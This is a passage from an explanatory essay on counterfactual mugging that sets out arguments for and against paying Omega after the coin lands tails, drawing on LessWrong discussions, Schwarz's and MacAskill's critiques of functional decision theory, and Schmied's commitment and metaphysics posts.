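A bolder argument is that decision theory is thinking we do in advance to guide our later choices. You are considering the problem now, before you know how any coin Omega tosses will land, and paying looks better from this position. If you expect to change your mind in front of Omega, you should be able to say what you will have learned by then, but you will have learned only that the coin landed tails, which is a case you have already considered.

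Someone who refuses to pay can object that this argument is circular, because judging the problem without knowing how the coin landed means averaging over heads again, and whether heads should count is the question. Her own standard is open to the same objection. If she judges theories by how well each choice turns out given what she will know at the time, she will end up endorsing whichever updateful theory she started with.

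The reflective argument is therefore strong for someone who has not yet met Omega and can still decide what kind of person to be. It is much weaker for the person in Nesov's story, who has to accept that a resolution she never made should still bind her. This is easy to overlook because the sum of money is small. Suppose Omega would have saved your life on heads, but only if you would let it cut off your hand on tails. You might well have agreed to that beforehand. But once the coin has landed tails and your life is not in danger, the fact that you would have agreed seems a poor reason to lose a hand.

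### Paying on both sides

In Nesov's problem, someone who refuses to pay after seeing tails ends up $100 better off than someone who pays. LessWrong participants Chris Leong and cousin_it independently came up with a variant that removes this advantage, the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it landed and asks you for $100 whichever side came up. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

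| Your policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The game amounts to two counterfactual muggings on the same coin. Being willing to pay on tails costs you $100 on tails and brings you $10,000 on heads, as in Nesov's problem, whatever you would do on heads. Being willing to pay on heads costs you $100 on heads and brings you $10,000 on tails. Someone who would pay on either side therefore gets $9,900 however the coin lands, while someone who would always refuse because the other side didn't come up gets nothing.

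The table also contains a $10,000 outcome, which you would get by refusing on the side that came up if you would have paid on the other. You can't aim for this by reasoning from the side you see, because the same reasoning would make you refuse on the other side too. You could decide in advance to pay only on tails, but then you lose $100 half the time.

Leong later replaced the prize with a penalty. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. Then it explains the game, tells you how the coin landed and asks you for $1. Once you have decided, Omega opens the envelope and does you $1 million worth of damage if it predicted that you would have refused. You therefore lose $1 if you always pay and $1 million if you always refuse.

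One reader objected that the other side of the coin did not exist, so nothing that happened there could matter. Someone else replied that Omega would then correctly predict a refusal on the other side and punish that reader in the world that did exist. Another reader worried that this version is extortion, which you may have reason to resist to discourage it. Leong responded by stipulating that nobody will ever know and that refusing will not deter Omega.

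The variant does refute one simple argument for keeping your money, which is that once you know how the coin landed, you can ignore what you would have done if it had landed the other way. In this variant, ignoring that can cost you $9,900 or a million dollars in the branch you are in.

Even if you should pay in the two-sided game, it is less clear that you should pay in the one-sided game. In the two-sided game, you can pay for selfish reasons that concern only the branch you are in. You would be answering almost the same question on heads and on tails, so if you pay now, Omega has very probably predicted that you would have paid on the other side, and you can expect to receive $10,000. EDT recommends paying for this reason, much as it recommends cooperating with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Paying $100 is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than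 0.01. In Nesov's problem, this reasoning doesn't support paying after tails, because you would get nothing in that branch.

One proposed repair is to make the two requests differ, say $100 on heads and $200 on tails, so that your answer to one no longer settles your answer to the other. This changes little, because someone who pays $100 for an excellent chance of $10,000 will almost certainly pay $200 for it, and the link between her answers needs a strength of only 0.02, instead of 0.01, to justify paying.

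A follower of EDT can collect $9,900 in the two-sided game and refuse to pay in Nesov's without inconsistency. A follower of CDT gets $0 in the two-sided game because she treats Omega's prediction as fixed. But she already accepts that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, so another such case is unlikely to change her mind. The two-sided game is the strongest challenge to someone who takes one box, wants to end up with more money, and whose best reason for refusing Omega is that the coin didn't land heads.

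### A bet on Omega's coin

Paying can also be made to look better on both sides of the coin in Nesov's original game, with the help of a bookmaker. Suppose that before the toss you can bet on Omega's coin at even odds. A payer who bets $5,050 on tails gets

- on heads, $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950;
- on tails, −$100 + $5,050 = $4,950.

A refuser who makes no bet gets $0 on both sides. She cannot catch up by betting. Say that she bets *X* dollars on heads, so that she wins *X* on heads and loses *X* on tails. The payer can then bet *X* − 5,050 on heads, where a negative number means a bet on tails. She gets

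- on heads, 10,000 + (*X* − 5,050) = 4,950 + *X*;
- on tails, −100 − (*X* − 5,050) = 4,950 − *X*.

With the right even bets on the coin, the payer ends up $4,950 ahead of the refuser whichever way it lands. No even bets can put the refuser ahead both ways, because an even bet only moves money from one side of the coin to the other. The payer's two results therefore always add up to $9,900, and the refuser's to $0.

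The sum is right, but choosing the stake requires knowing enough about the game before the toss, which Nesov rules out. Anyone who knew early enough to place the bet could also have signed a contract to pay.

Even if you did place the bet, it gives you no new reason to pay when Omega asks. If the coin lands tails, you win $5,050, which you can keep in full by refusing or reduce to $4,950 by paying. An updateful chooser refuses. Omega foresees this, so if the coin lands heads, the chooser gets no reward and loses the stake, which makes the bet safe only for someone who would pay anyway.

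Betting with a bookmaker removes one objection to being a payer, that it is a gamble a cautious person might sensibly turn down. The bet guarantees her $4,950, although she needs $5,050 to stake. Alice doesn't need a bookmaker, because if she never shows her card she loses 25¢ whatever she draws. If she shows low cards instead, she can make her losses equal by betting 50¢ on a high card before she draws, but she then loses 50¢ every time.

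### Could you be the simulation?

Perhaps the person Omega asks can't be sure that the coin landed tails, although we have assumed so far that she knows it. Suppose that Omega predicts your choice by simulating you in enough detail that the simulation is conscious and has all your memories. If the coin lands heads, Omega tells the simulation that it landed tails and asks it for $100, and if the coin lands tails, Omega asks you. Whoever hears the request can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation.

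If the two are equally likely, paying has an expected value of

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

where the $10,000 goes to the original. An updateful chooser can accept this calculation. She counts heads because, for all she knows, the coin did land heads and she is the means by which Omega is finding out what she would do.

The argument works only if Omega makes its prediction by creating a conscious copy of you, which nothing in the problem requires. You can often predict whether a friend would lend you money without creating a conscious copy of her, and Omega might likewise predict your choice from your character or from what you have written about the problem. An honest Omega also could not tell a conscious simulation that the coin had landed tails when it had landed heads.

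A selfish simulation might not care about the original either. She will never spend the $10,000, and she may stop existing as soon as she has answered. She will want to pay only if she cares about the original, perhaps because she regards the original and herself as the same person.

The probability of one half causes trouble too. In a comment on the simulation argument, one reader imagined an Omega that asks for $101 and offers only $100 on the other side. Being a payer is now a bad bet, since it loses 50¢ on average. But suppose Omega runs two simulations on heads instead of one. Three equally likely people might now hear the request, and two of them are simulations, so paying seems to be worth

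2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

Anyone who reasons like this will lose money if she plays often enough, although she calculates a profit every time.

The reply was that neither simulation can earn the $100 alone. Omega gives the original the money only once, however many copies agree to pay, so each copy should take credit for just $50. The sum becomes 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, or about −33¢, and she refuses. This gives the right answer, but only because dividing the credit by the number of simulations cancels the effect of counting them. She is left comparing an even chance of losing $101 with an even chance of gaining $100, which she could have done before the toss without thinking about simulations.

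Another case from the same discussion adds a friend with no money and no influence over Omega, which predicts without simulating anyone. Whenever the coin lands heads, your friend runs a simulation of you that hears the request you would have heard on tails. If you count only what your answer causes, paying costs you $100 if you are real and achieves nothing if you are the simulation. But if you follow EDT and Omega is perfect, paying is evidence that Omega predicted it, and you can no longer rule out heads because you might be the simulation. EDT would now recommend paying because of your friend's simulation, even though the simulation has no effect on the game.

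The simulation argument is also of little use to Alice, who has no cause to suspect that she exists only in Bob's imagination.

### Psy-Kosh's problem

Another route to paying starts from a case in which real people hear the request on both sides of the coin. A LessWrong participant called Psy-Kosh invented it as a "non-anthropic" version of a puzzle about copies of a person. (Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that you exist, or from how many people like you exist.)

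Ten people who all want to help the same charity sit in separate rooms. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of the ten, chosen at random, becomes a "decider". On tails, nine of them do. Each person learns only whether she is a decider, and every decider must then say "yea" or "nay". If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. Otherwise the donation is as follows.

| All deciders say | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) | Average before the toss | Average given that you are a decider |
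|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yea" | $100 | $1,000 | $550 | $910 |
| "Nay" | $700 | $700 | $700 | $700 |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, they would choose "nay". But you are nine times as likely to become a decider on tails as on heads, so on learning that you are one you should be 90% sure of tails. "Yea" now appears to be worth

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910,

and every decider wants to abandon the plan.

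Saying "nay" corresponds to paying Omega. Compared with "yea", it costs the charity $300 on tails and gets it an extra $600 on heads. Before the toss, this is an average gain of $150, but to a decider it looks like an average loss of $210.

The two problems become more alike as the group grows. With a thousand people, 999 are deciders if the coin lands tails and one is if it lands heads. A decider is then 99.9% sure of tails, and "nay" looks $299.10 worse to her than "yea", even though the plan to say "nay" is still $150 better on average.

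Suppose Omega asks whether you will pay without telling you how the coin landed. It asks 90% of the time on tails and 10% of the time on heads, and when it doesn't ask, it acts on its prediction of your answer. Raising the 90% to 100% and lowering the 10% to zero gives counterfactual mugging. If it is right to stick to a plan to pay when you are 90% sure of tails, and still right at 99.9%, it would be strange for the right answer to change when you become completely sure.

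How much this proves depends on why the $910 figure is wrong. According to one answer in *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, "yea" does not really yield $910, because nine of the ten people will infer correctly how the coin landed but one will be wrong, and half the time that person is in charge. When the coin lands heads, the only decider has good reason to believe it landed tails.

But $910 is the correct average for the occasions when you are a decider. You are one only half the time. When you are not, the coin probably landed heads, and if the deciders say "yea" the average donation is only

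0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190.

Before the toss, the plan is worth $550, the average of $910 and $190. A decider who prefers "yea" has her probabilities right, but she has left out the occasions when somebody else decides by the same reasoning and the charity does badly.

One way to include them is to divide the responsibility. On tails, nine people make the decision together, so each takes credit for a ninth of the result. On heads, the sole decider takes credit for all of it. This reduces the nine-to-one odds in favour of tails to one to one, and "yea" is worth $550 again. You can therefore update and still stick to the plan of saying "nay", which weakens the argument from Psy-Kosh's problem to paying Omega. In Nesov's game, you alone decide on tails and nobody decides on heads, so dividing the responsibility changes nothing. You could consistently say "nay" to Psy-Kosh and refuse Omega.

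The ten people also share a goal, while Omega's $10,000 would have gone only to you. *Anthropic Decision Theory* shows that in problems with several similar agents, the right decision can depend on whether they are selfish or altruistic. It also lets such agents treat their choices as linked, because if they all act on the belief that they will choose alike, that belief comes true. This reasoning fits Psy-Kosh's deciders, who want the same thing and have the same information. In counterfactual mugging, you have no such partner if the coin lands heads, because you then never hear the request.

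### Minds that nobody runs

Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author, argues that when the coin lands heads, someone does make the decision, in a sense, even though she doesn't exist. Fallenstein calls her an *l-zombie*, short for "logical zombie", meaning a possible person who would be conscious if anyone ran a computer program that worked through her thoughts, but nobody ever does.

If you had been an l-zombie, a mind that nobody runs, your program would still contain the thought "I am conscious, so I must exist", and the thought would be false. Fallenstein argues that relying on the thought does no harm, because everyone who actually has it is right. Acting on it is usually harmless too, because what an l-zombie would do makes no difference to the world.

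An l-zombie's reasoning does make a difference in Omega's game. If the coin lands heads, nobody hears Omega's request, but whether you get the $10,000 depends on how you would have answered it. If the l-zombie who would have heard the request reasons "I can hear Omega, so the coin landed tails, so I should keep my money", you lose the $10,000. You reason the same way she does, so the usual excuse for trusting your experience fails when Omega asks you for money.

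Fallenstein applies the argument to much higher stakes. Omega tosses a biased coin to decide whether to speak to you. The chance is only one in a thousand, but the coin lands that way. Omega then offers either to destroy humanity or to give it a wonderful future by creating a friendly AI. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have done the opposite of whatever it predicted you would choose here. A policy of asking for destruction therefore saves humanity 999 times out of a thousand. Fallenstein concludes that you should ask for destruction and be deeply sad about it.

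The l-zombie argument applies to a case that the argument from reflective consistency does not cover. Suppose that Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple if it had landed on the reward side. You have always known that the star is not purple, so you could never have gained by becoming someone who pays. In 2010 Fallenstein therefore thought that you had no reason to pay. Fallenstein's later view is that you should probably pay even here, because if the coin had landed on the reward side, an l-zombie could not trust what she seems to know about the star either.

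One objection to the l-zombie argument is that Omega may be unable to work out your answer without running you. It is hard to say how tracing every step of a program by hand differs from running it. But if Omega predicts that way, the person on heads is a conscious simulation, and the previous argument applies instead. The l-zombie argument applies when Omega predicts by some shortcut.

A refuser can do better by accepting the claims about l-zombies but saying that she doesn't care what happens in worlds where nobody has the experience she is having now. She can then keep the probability of heads at one half, rather than lowering it to zero, and still make the same choices as if she had updated. In *SUDT*, a post on the simple version of UDT, Fallenstein admits that the l-zombie argument is not compelling until someone deals with this possibility.

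You might also be indifferent in this way only about your own interests. Since you would still care about other people in every possible world, you would say "nay" for Psy-Kosh's charity and choose as Fallenstein recommends for humanity. But you would refuse to give Omega $100 for the sake of a richer self who doesn't exist. This may be why paying tends to look most reasonable when other people benefit.

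### Paying because you might be wrong

You may find none of these arguments conclusive and still think that one of them could be right. With Nesov's stakes, a small doubt is enough. Suppose you give probability *c* to the view that the ex ante sum should guide you, so that paying is worth $4,950, and probability 1 − *c* to the view that it simply loses $100. Paying then comes out ahead if

4,950*c* > 100(1 − *c*),

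which means that *c* is above about 0.02, or one chance in fifty.

This argument assumes that you can add up dollars across rival theories of rational choice, and someone convinced that she should refuse will deny that $4,950 in a branch she has ruled out can weigh against a real $100. It also addresses only how to act when you are unsure which theory is correct, and leaves open which one is. It depends heavily on the large reward in Nesov's version. In the card game, Alice gains 25¢ by hiding a low card on the ex ante calculation and loses 25¢ on the ex post one, so the argument supports hiding it only if she thinks the case for silence is more likely right than wrong.

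## What are the arguments for refusing?

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can agree that being a payer was a good bet before the toss, but object that the bet is now over. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* argued that Omega has already tossed the coin, and handing over $100 now does not raise your chance of ever getting $10,000.

She also knows more than she did before the toss. The $4,950 is an average for someone who doesn't know how the coin will land, and she knows it landed tails. If you take an umbrella because there is an even chance of rain, and the day turns out sunny, you don't open it because it might have rained. Defenders of paying reply that her plan already included paying on tails. But accepting that small loss made sense only in exchange for a large gain on heads, and now that the coin has landed tails, she will never receive that gain.

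### A coin that could only land tails

Nesov's postscript makes this argument stronger. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum event with two possible outcomes has both, each in its own branch of reality. If such an event decided Omega's coin toss, another version of you would see heads and would receive $10,000 if you are a payer. If you cared about that other version, you could pay without ignoring anything you had learned. You would know that you were in the tails branch, but the heads branch would exist too, and under EDT your payment would be good evidence that Omega had rewarded the person there.

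So Nesov makes the coin deterministic. It lands tails in almost every branch, and he stipulates that you don't care about the exceptions. The probability of one half then reflects only your uncertainty before the toss.

This affects Nesov's question of whether paying counts as winning. If Omega played with a thousand payers and tossed a separate coin for each, the payers would collect about $4.95 million in total, which would be evidence for their reasoning. Nesov's game happens once, with a coin that was always going to land tails, so its only payer has lost $100. She can still say that her policy had the higher expected value, but that relies on a standard of good reasoning that she has no winnings to support.

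Another reader asked why the predictor should reward payers at all, and invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If a box contains No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, then before you open it, being a payer is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and being a refuser is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 0.33. Nesov answered that you commit to paying in exactly the situation he described, where Omega has turned up. That seems fair, but it is slightly awkward for an updateless chooser, since she knows that Omega has turned up only because she has observed it.

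### A disposition worth having and an act worth doing

It can be good to be the kind of person who does something that is bad to do. Derek Parfit called this *rational irrationality*. In his example, an armed robber threatens your children to make you open a safe, and you take a drug that temporarily makes you so irrational that threats don't work on you. Taking the drug is rational, but what you do under its influence is still irrational, even though you are better off for being in that state.

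A refuser can apply the same distinction to Omega: the best disposition to have before the toss is to pay, but the best act after tails is to keep the money. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* describes MacAskill's version of this idea, "Global CDT", as applying causal decision theory separately to acts, rules, dispositions and whole personalities. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran expressed a similar view in a comment on Schmied's post. He thinks that which act is rational and which decision algorithm is rational are separate questions, and that Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm does not always output the rational act. He compares this to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism, where the rule with the best consequences can require an act that does not have the best consequences.

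The usual reply is that you cannot have the disposition to pay and also keep the money. One defender of paying wrote under *Counterfactual Mugging* that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, then "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X."

This is true, but it persuades only someone who still wants to have the disposition. The hitchhiker still wants it because it got her home, but a selfish person who has just heard "tails" doesn't, because it was worth having only by the probabilities she held before the toss. Schmied counts this against Global CDT. He argues that once you know a deterministic coin has landed tails, an updateful theory gives no weight to heads, even when it evaluates dispositions. A refuser would say that this result is correct.

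### Should you stick to a plan?

The philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* holds that it can be rational to carry out a good plan even when, at that point, you would do better to abandon it. He contrasted the resolute chooser with a *sophisticated* one, who foresees which plans she would abandon and chooses among the others. If she knew about Omega's game in advance, a sophisticated chooser would buy Nesov's contract, while a resolute chooser would decide to pay Omega without it and save the price of the contract.

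Brian Hedden defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that what you ought to do at a given moment depends only on your beliefs and aims at that moment. A plan you made earlier may matter, for instance if breaking it would upset someone, but your past self has no special authority over you. The person in front of Omega believes that the coin landed tails and wants money, so on this view she should keep her $100.

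Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines several arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some of them rely on the claim that it is rational not to reconsider a question you have already settled. These don't apply to the person in Nesov's story, who had never heard of the game and so never settled the question. They apply better to Alice, who knows the rules before she draws, so she can resolve to hide whatever card she gets and not reconsider.

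Other arguments evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single acts. If a way of deliberating is beneficial, it may be rational to act on it even when it goes against your present preferences. This is close to what updateless theories recommend, and it would also apply to Nesov's agent. But she has to specify when she is judging the benefit. A way of deliberating that leads people to pay Omega is beneficial on average before the toss but has cost her $100 after it, so the original disagreement remains.

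### Schwarz on paying a blackmailer

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He published his objections in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain that you will never face a similar situation again.

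FDT recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer, because people who refuse are much less likely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz finds this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this is not much of an objection, since neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdict from premises that both sides accept. He could say the same about counterfactual mugging, where Omega's $10,000 is no longer available once the coin has landed tails.

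Schwarz then asks whether FDT agents do better. Among people facing the blackmailer's demand, those who follow CDT lose a dollar and those who follow FDT are ruined. Over a whole life, people known to follow FDT may do better because they face fewer demands. Schwarz grants that an engineer building a selfish agent would care about how it does over its whole life. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. By that test, refusing to pay Omega after tails does better by $100.

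An engineer designing an agent would not always choose FDT. Schwarz imagines someone who offers FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents excellent ones. Defenders dismiss cases like this as unfair, because for any theory you can invent somebody who punishes its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals when the outcome depends on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the problem at hand. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. He knows of no independent standard of fairness by which FDT always does best.

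In *Procreation*, his strangest case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. He would rather exist, even miserably, so FDT recommends that he have children. A follower of CDT in his place would stay childless and be much happier.

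One reader objected that the cases in which FDT does worse are impossible if prediction is perfect, because an infallible blackmailer never threatens anyone who would refuse to pay, so no FDT agent is ruined. Schwarz answered that he meant his predictors to be fallible. The reader's objection does not help to defend paying Omega, because even with perfect prediction, Omega still asks payers for $100 whenever the coin lands tails.

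Schwarz does think that cases like blackmail matter in real life, but he suggests handling them by changing what an agent cares about rather than her decision theory. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer even if she follows CDT, and blackmailers will learn to avoid her. In the card game, a player willing to give up more than a dollar to avoid showing her card would hide a low one whatever she thought Bob would say. Similarly, someone who would feel worse about refusing Omega than about losing $100 should pay. But she is paying to avoid that feeling, so her case gives us no reason to think that someone who cares only about the money should pay.

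He also objects to FDT on technical grounds. An agent using FDT supposes, falsely, that her decision procedure returns a different answer from its real one. If she remains certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing this, her probabilities violate the laws of probability, because some of the facts she is certain of logically rule out the supposition. This objection doesn't apply to someone who follows updateless EDT in paying Omega.

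### MacAskill's bomb

The best-known objection to FDT comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. In *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019), he accepts some of what the theory's defenders say but argues that it has several fatal problems. His main example is called *Bomb*.

You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left you a note saying she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you did.

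Almost everyone would pay $100 to take the right box. FDT recommends taking the left box, because people who would do so nearly always find it empty and save $100. The expected costs, calculated in advance, support FDT's recommendation unless your life is worth an extraordinary amount. A policy of taking the right box always costs $100. If dying is as bad for you as losing *V* dollars, a policy of taking the left box costs *V* × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, which is less than $100 as long as *V* is below 10²⁶.

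MacAskill says that FDT violates a basic principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If you are certain what state the world is in and what each option will give you, you should choose the option that gives you the most. Someone facing Omega after tails is certain of both, so the principle requires her to keep her money. Alice does not know exactly what silence would cost her, because that depends on what Bob says. But she knows that showing a low card costs her nothing and that silence can't cost her less, so the reasoning behind the principle favours showing it. The principle also implies that the hitchhiker should not pay the driver once she is home. Anyone who thinks she should pay rejects the principle, and so needs some other reason for refusing Omega.

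In all these problems, following the policy that does better on average means accepting a loss you can foresee. The problems differ in how bad the loss is, how often it happens and why.

| Updateless policy | Cost in the bad case | How often its followers face the bad case | Benefit in the other case | Does the bad case require a mistaken prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | $100 | Half the time | $10,000 | No |
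| Hide a low card | 25¢ | Half the time | 75¢ | No |
| Take the left box in Bomb | Your life | Once in a trillion trillion times | $100 | Yes |

Bomb is persuasive largely because the loss is so horrible. The loss in counterfactual mugging is milder, but in one respect the case is a better objection to updateless theories, because people who follow them lose money even when the predictor makes no mistakes. In Bomb, they can reply that the terrible case would almost never happen.

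Defenders of functional decision theory argue that objecting to it with the bomb case is like criticising a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses, when the odds are a trillion trillion to one that it will do better. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes the case in full and sets out to refute MacAskill's use of it, and a LessWrong post from August 2025 still blames the critics in its title, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. The gambling comparison is fair for someone choosing a strategy, but it is less persuasive for someone looking at the bomb, since a gambler who could see that his next bet would lose would not place it.

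They have a better complaint about how MacAskill sets up the case. In his version, the predictor works by simulating you, so you might wonder whether you are the simulation, with no real bomb in front of you. He also leaves it unclear whether she predicted how you would react to her note. Schmied's rewritten version, *Bomb\**, removes both problems. The predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb in the left box, without using a simulation. The right box now holds a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. FDT still recommends burning to death, so the objection also applies to *Bomb\**.

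One reader of Schmied found it easy to take one box in Newcomb's problem, partly because they would lose little by being wrong, but thought the same humility favored the opposite choice when the alternative was death. Suppose you value your life at $10 million and are unsure whether the ex ante sum should guide you. You gain about $100 by taking the left box if the sum should guide you and lose about $10 million if it should not, so you would have to be more than 99.999% sure of the updateless view to take it. With Nesov's stakes, a confidence of about 2% was enough to support paying. Someone undecided between the two views could therefore pay Omega and still avoid the bomb.

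MacAskill also argues that FDT is deeply indeterminate, because it is often unclear whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is like ours except that it puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours does not. The two calculators are doing the same sums if the local convention reverses the sign's meaning, and different ones if it doesn't, but nothing inside them settles which convention applies. An FDT agent has to answer such questions to decide whether a predictor's reasoning depends on its own. Nesov avoids the difficulty by stipulating that Omega predicts your choice correctly. But a real Bob merely thinks about Alice in his own way, and it is hard to say whether he is running any part of her decision procedure.

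### Do the two sides answer different questions?

If acts and policies are separate things to evaluate, payers and refusers may not disagree, because refusing can be the best act even though paying is the best policy. Abram Demski attributes a view like this to MacAskill and argues against it in *coherent care*.

Demski distinguishes between giving advice and designing an agent. An adviser takes the agent's beliefs and options at one moment as given and says which option is best. A designer puts a whole decision procedure into a problem and sees how well it does on average. Demski prefers the designer's approach because it can reveal when a problem describes a situation a given agent would never be in. He says that accepting Omega's deal is better by this standard.

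Demski's deeper argument is that an agent is a collection of parts and decisions that work together for its purposes, as a shark's skin, a chinchilla's teeth and an animal's search for food do. Good advice should not set them against each other. Advising someone to keep her $100 after tails does that, because it saves her a little if the coin lands tails but costs her a great deal if it lands heads.

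Demski's conclusion applies to people who agree to judge decision procedures by their average performance, and a refuser can dispute that standard. She can also deny that the decisions share a purpose. Demski himself sketches a version of UDT in which an agent is uncertain about her values and her observations can affect her aims. If her aims vary finely enough with her observations, he says, the right behaviour is completely updateful. A selfish person might claim that her own case is like this, because after tails she wants money for the person who saw tails, not for someone who would have seen heads.

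*Decision Theory Anti-realism* questions whether we can say which theory is better without specifying what we are supposing. A physical agent will do whatever its programming and the laws of physics dictate, so to compare theories we have to consider what would happen if things were different. If a miracle overrode your programming just as you were about to answer Omega, you would do better if it made you refuse. If someone had reprogrammed you before the toss, you would have done better on average if they had made you pay. Neither supposition is a mistake, but a refuser can say that only the miracle resembles her choice, because she is deciding after the toss.

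### Paying as a commitment

Schmied tries to settle the dispute by treating updatelessness as a theory of commitment, separate from decision theory. Decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how you should bind your future self to choices that are not. On this view, paying after tails can be irrational, as refusers say, even if the payer was right to become someone who pays.

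He means a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. He describes it as a psychological change, a sense of loyalty to your past self that can last even when acting on it does you no good. He thinks this is a normal human ability, like telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which may be enough to get you out of bed. To show what the commitment could require, he writes a long monologue for someone facing Bomb\*, who weeps, reaches for the glitter bomb, finds that he can't betray his past self, and takes the box that kills him.

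Several of Schmied's readers would not go that far. One said he would pay a few hundred dollars because his past self would have wanted him to, but would not burn to death for that reason. Another pointed out that somebody could always set up a situation that punishes people for having made the commitment. Schmied calls the commitment tautologically good because it covers only what it would be good to commit to, but the second reader's point shows that whether making it turns out well still depends on the situations you meet.

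Defenders of updatelessness object to what Schmied concedes. Wei Dai, commenting on Schmied's post, did not want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational until someone had ruled out a more elegant account, on which people should be rational all the time. A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, argued that a causal agent who makes a grand commitment becomes what LessWrong users call "Son-of-CDT" rather than an FDT agent. Such an agent honours commitments only as far as a causal agent would have had reason to make them, and it loses to anyone who committed earlier.

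For Nesov's problem, the commitment reading favours the refuser more than Schmied's presentation suggests, since the person in Nesov's story never made the commitment.

### Are the other branches real?

Schmied does not think that the commitment reading is the whole truth. In another post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he concentrates on agents who have had no chance to commit, such as an AI that somebody blackmails the moment it comes into existence. If such an agent should refuse to pay the blackmailer, he argues, the reason has to be a claim about what is real. He finds three candidates:

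- Other branches of reality exist, and the agent's refusal prevents blackmail there.
- The refusal makes it the case that the blackmail never happened.
- The agent may be inside an abstract computation, the one that settles what the blackmailer does in the physical world.

Schmied does not apply this analysis to counterfactual mugging, but doing so shows that paying Omega is much harder to justify than refusing a blackmailer. The idea that your choice makes your present situation impossible does not help justify paying, because the coin can land tails for payers and refusers alike. If other branches exist, a payer may benefit someone in a branch where the coin landed heads. If you might be an abstract computation, you might be the one Omega consults if the coin lands heads, and your answer would then decide whether somebody receives $10,000.

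Nesov's deterministic coin excludes ordinary quantum branches, but updateless theorists have considered other ways in which a heads world could be real. Replying to Schmied, Dai pointed out that his own original post on UDT explicitly suggested taking seriously the possibility that all mathematical structures physically exist. A world in which Omega's coin lands heads is presumably one of these structures. Dai added that an agent might instead have preferences about such structures without believing they physically exist. Schmied regards caring about unreal branches as a formal trick, because he doubts that anyone would care about something they did not believe, at gut level, to be real.

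Some of Schmied's readers thought he was asking for too much metaphysics. They argued that someone can hold ordinary views about what exists and still think an act is good when it belongs to the most successful strategy, just as we can assign probabilities to outcomes without believing in a separate world for each. Schmied replied that acting as though your own situation might be impossible is a metaphysical stance whether or not you admit it, and a far stronger one than using probabilities.

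His diagnosis of why refusing is attractive seems right. If the heads branch was never real, nobody gains from your $100, and most people find that decisive. But knowing whether the branch is real would not settle what to do. A selfish person might believe in it and still refuse, because the money would go to someone else. Another person might be sure that it doesn't exist and pay anyway, because she thinks she should follow a good policy even when she loses money by it. Schmied says in the introduction to his series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, that he ends by arguing that the metaphysics is true, so he sides with the updateless theorists.

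## Which earlier state of knowledge should the policy be judged from?

Anyone who pays Omega because paying is the best policy has to say which state of knowledge she is judging the policy from. Once she knows the coin landed tails, the policy is worth −$100. Its expected value is $4,950 when judged from a state of knowledge in which the coin could still land either way. But the person in Nesov's story was never in that state while she knew the rules, because she first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

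With a fair coin, the choice of earlier state matters little. Nobody had any evidence about the toss, so at any earlier time the agent would have put the chance of heads at one half. In other versions of the problem, the probability can depend on which earlier state is chosen, so people who agree that you should do what you would have committed to can still disagree about what that is.

### Where does the one half come from?

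MBlume, a LessWrong participant, raised the question in July 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*. In MBlume's version, Omega's reward and request are both 1,000 units of utility, so the answer depends entirely on the odds. An urn containing one marble replaces the coin. If the marble is blue, Omega asks for payment. If it is red, Omega rewards people who would have paid.

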